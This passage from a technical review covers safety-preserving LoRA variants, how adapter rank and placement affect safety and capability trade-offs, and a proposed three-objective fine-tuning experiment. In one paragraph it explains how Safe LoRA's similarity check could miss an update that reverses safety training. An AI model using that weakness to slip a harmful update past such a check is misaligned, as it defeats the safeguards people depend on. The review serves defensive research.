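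Constraints can work when only an adapter is trained. Entesari and Fazlyab trained rank-32 adapters on the attention layers, using data that was half harmful. With their constraint, the model lost less safety than it did with standard weighted and constrained methods. Like the work on Panacea, HoE and Rewarded Soups, their study doesn't include a comparison with full fine-tuning.

### Adapters designed to preserve safety

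Some variants of LoRA restrict the adapter further so that learning a new task doesn't undo earlier safety training. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) states this aim as a constrained problem of improving performance on the new task while preserving the model's behaviour on harmful prompts. The variants differ in how they approximate that constraint.

*Safe LoRA* (2024) works on the finished adapter and needs no extra data or training. For each layer, it subtracts the model's weights before safety training from its weights afterwards, and uses the difference to define a set of safety directions. It then projects the adapter's update onto those directions, and replaces the update with the projection if the similarity between the two is below a threshold. In tests on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with training data that was partly or wholly malicious, this reduced safety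 risks while retaining performance on the new task.

The similarity test could miss an update that partly reversed the safety training. Such an update would lie along the same directions with the opposite sign, so the projection would leave it nearly unchanged. The threshold also needs tuning. *SafeMERGE* (2025), which applied Safe LoRA to several Llama and Qwen models, tried values from 0.1 to 1.0. A higher threshold replaces more of the updates, so the choice of threshold sets the trade-off between safety and learning the task.

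Other variants act at different points. SaLoRA is designed to preserve the model's internal signals on safety prompts. AsFT checks the direction of every training step, so that it can be corrected before the adapter has drifted. *Safe Pruning LoRA* removes the adapter from layers where it weakens safety. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* repairs the model afterwards by raising its loss on harmful content while protecting its performance on the task. The paper reports that a model's loss on harmful content keeps its overall shape after both LoRA and other kinds of fine-tuning, and interprets this as a sign that fine-tuning displaces safety behaviour without erasing it.

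The published results don't show which variant is best. Vishnubhotla and colleagues point out that the tests of Safe LoRA and SaLoRA used different ranks, layers, learning rates, harmful questions and judges. These methods preserve the balance a model already has, so a developer who wants a safer or fairer model than the original needs a method that can change that balance.

### What the rank does to the trade-off

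The experiments disagree about rank, partly because they train for different things:

| Study | Training | Effect of rank |
|---|---|---|
| Xue and Mirzasoleiman | Refusals only | Rank 1 gave the best or nearly the best trade-off |
| Mou and colleagues | Refusals only | Slight: very high ranks weakened safety, very low ones cost more ability |
| Plaut | Safety and helpfulness | Ranks 16 and 64 were about the same |
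| Yang and colleagues | Three classification tasks | Higher ranks were better, up to 32 |

A low rank worked well when the model had one simple behaviour to learn, and a higher rank helped when one adapter had to learn several tasks. This pattern is tentative because there are only four studies, and Plaut's results don't clearly fit it.

An adapter's capacity is unlikely to be the main problem in reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines estimate that a reward for a correct answer conveys at most about one bit of information per response. One of their runs, with 10,000 problems and 32 responses to each, would convey about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters. Three yes-or-no rewards would convey under a million bits. But an adapter with room for all this information could distort the balance between the objectives' gradients.

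Raising the rank also adds fewer useful directions than the higher rank allows. Zhu and colleagues trained rank-128 adapters on GPT-2 with AdamW, a standard optimiser. Each step could use up to 256 directions, but a few of them accounted for most of its size. Another optimiser, Muon, spread each step more evenly across the directions and gained more from higher ranks. A comparison of ranks that uses only AdamW may therefore understate what a larger adapter could do.

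The adapter's placement also matters. Thinking Machines found that adapters on the attention layers alone did worse than adapters of about the same size on the feed-forward layers. In the reasoning models, Xue and Mirzasoleiman got their best trade-offs by adapting a single matrix in each feed-forward layer, and adapting only the 16 middle layers worked nearly as well as adapting all 48.

### The missing three-objective experiment

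No published experiment appears to use PEFT to optimise usefulness, safety and fairness to social groups together. *GA-LoRA* and EvoPref, the evolutionary method of Guo and colleagues, come closest. Both train adapters on three objectives, but the third is honesty rather than fairness. EvoPref doesn't use gradients, so it avoids the distortion that *GA-LoRA* describes, although its adapters can still represent only low-rank changes.

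There is even less evidence on prompt-based PEFT. COS-DPO trains a prefix, but only together with LoRA adapters, and fairness is not one of its objectives. Yang and colleagues leave prefix-tuning, a related prompt-based method, to future work.

The missing experiment would train the same model on the same data with full fine-tuning, LoRA at a low and a high rank, and a prompt-based method. Each would need its own learning rate and a range of objective weights or safety limits, to compare whole Pareto fronts. The tests would have to include XSTest and both halves of BBQ, to catch needless refusals, and compare how helpful the model is to different groups. The baseline would be an adapter trained for usefulness alone.

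Ten trade-offs for each of the four kinds of training, with three runs of each, would take 120 runs. If each run took about 20 GPU-hours, as in Plaut's study, the experiment would need about 100 GPU-days, a quarter of what that study used. Full fine-tuning needs more memory, but the amount would be manageable for a model of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. At intervals during training, the researchers could also compute each objective's full gradient and the part that the adapter retains. If LoRA produced a worse front, these measurements would help show whether the adapter had distorted the balance between the objectives or lacked the capacity to learn all three.
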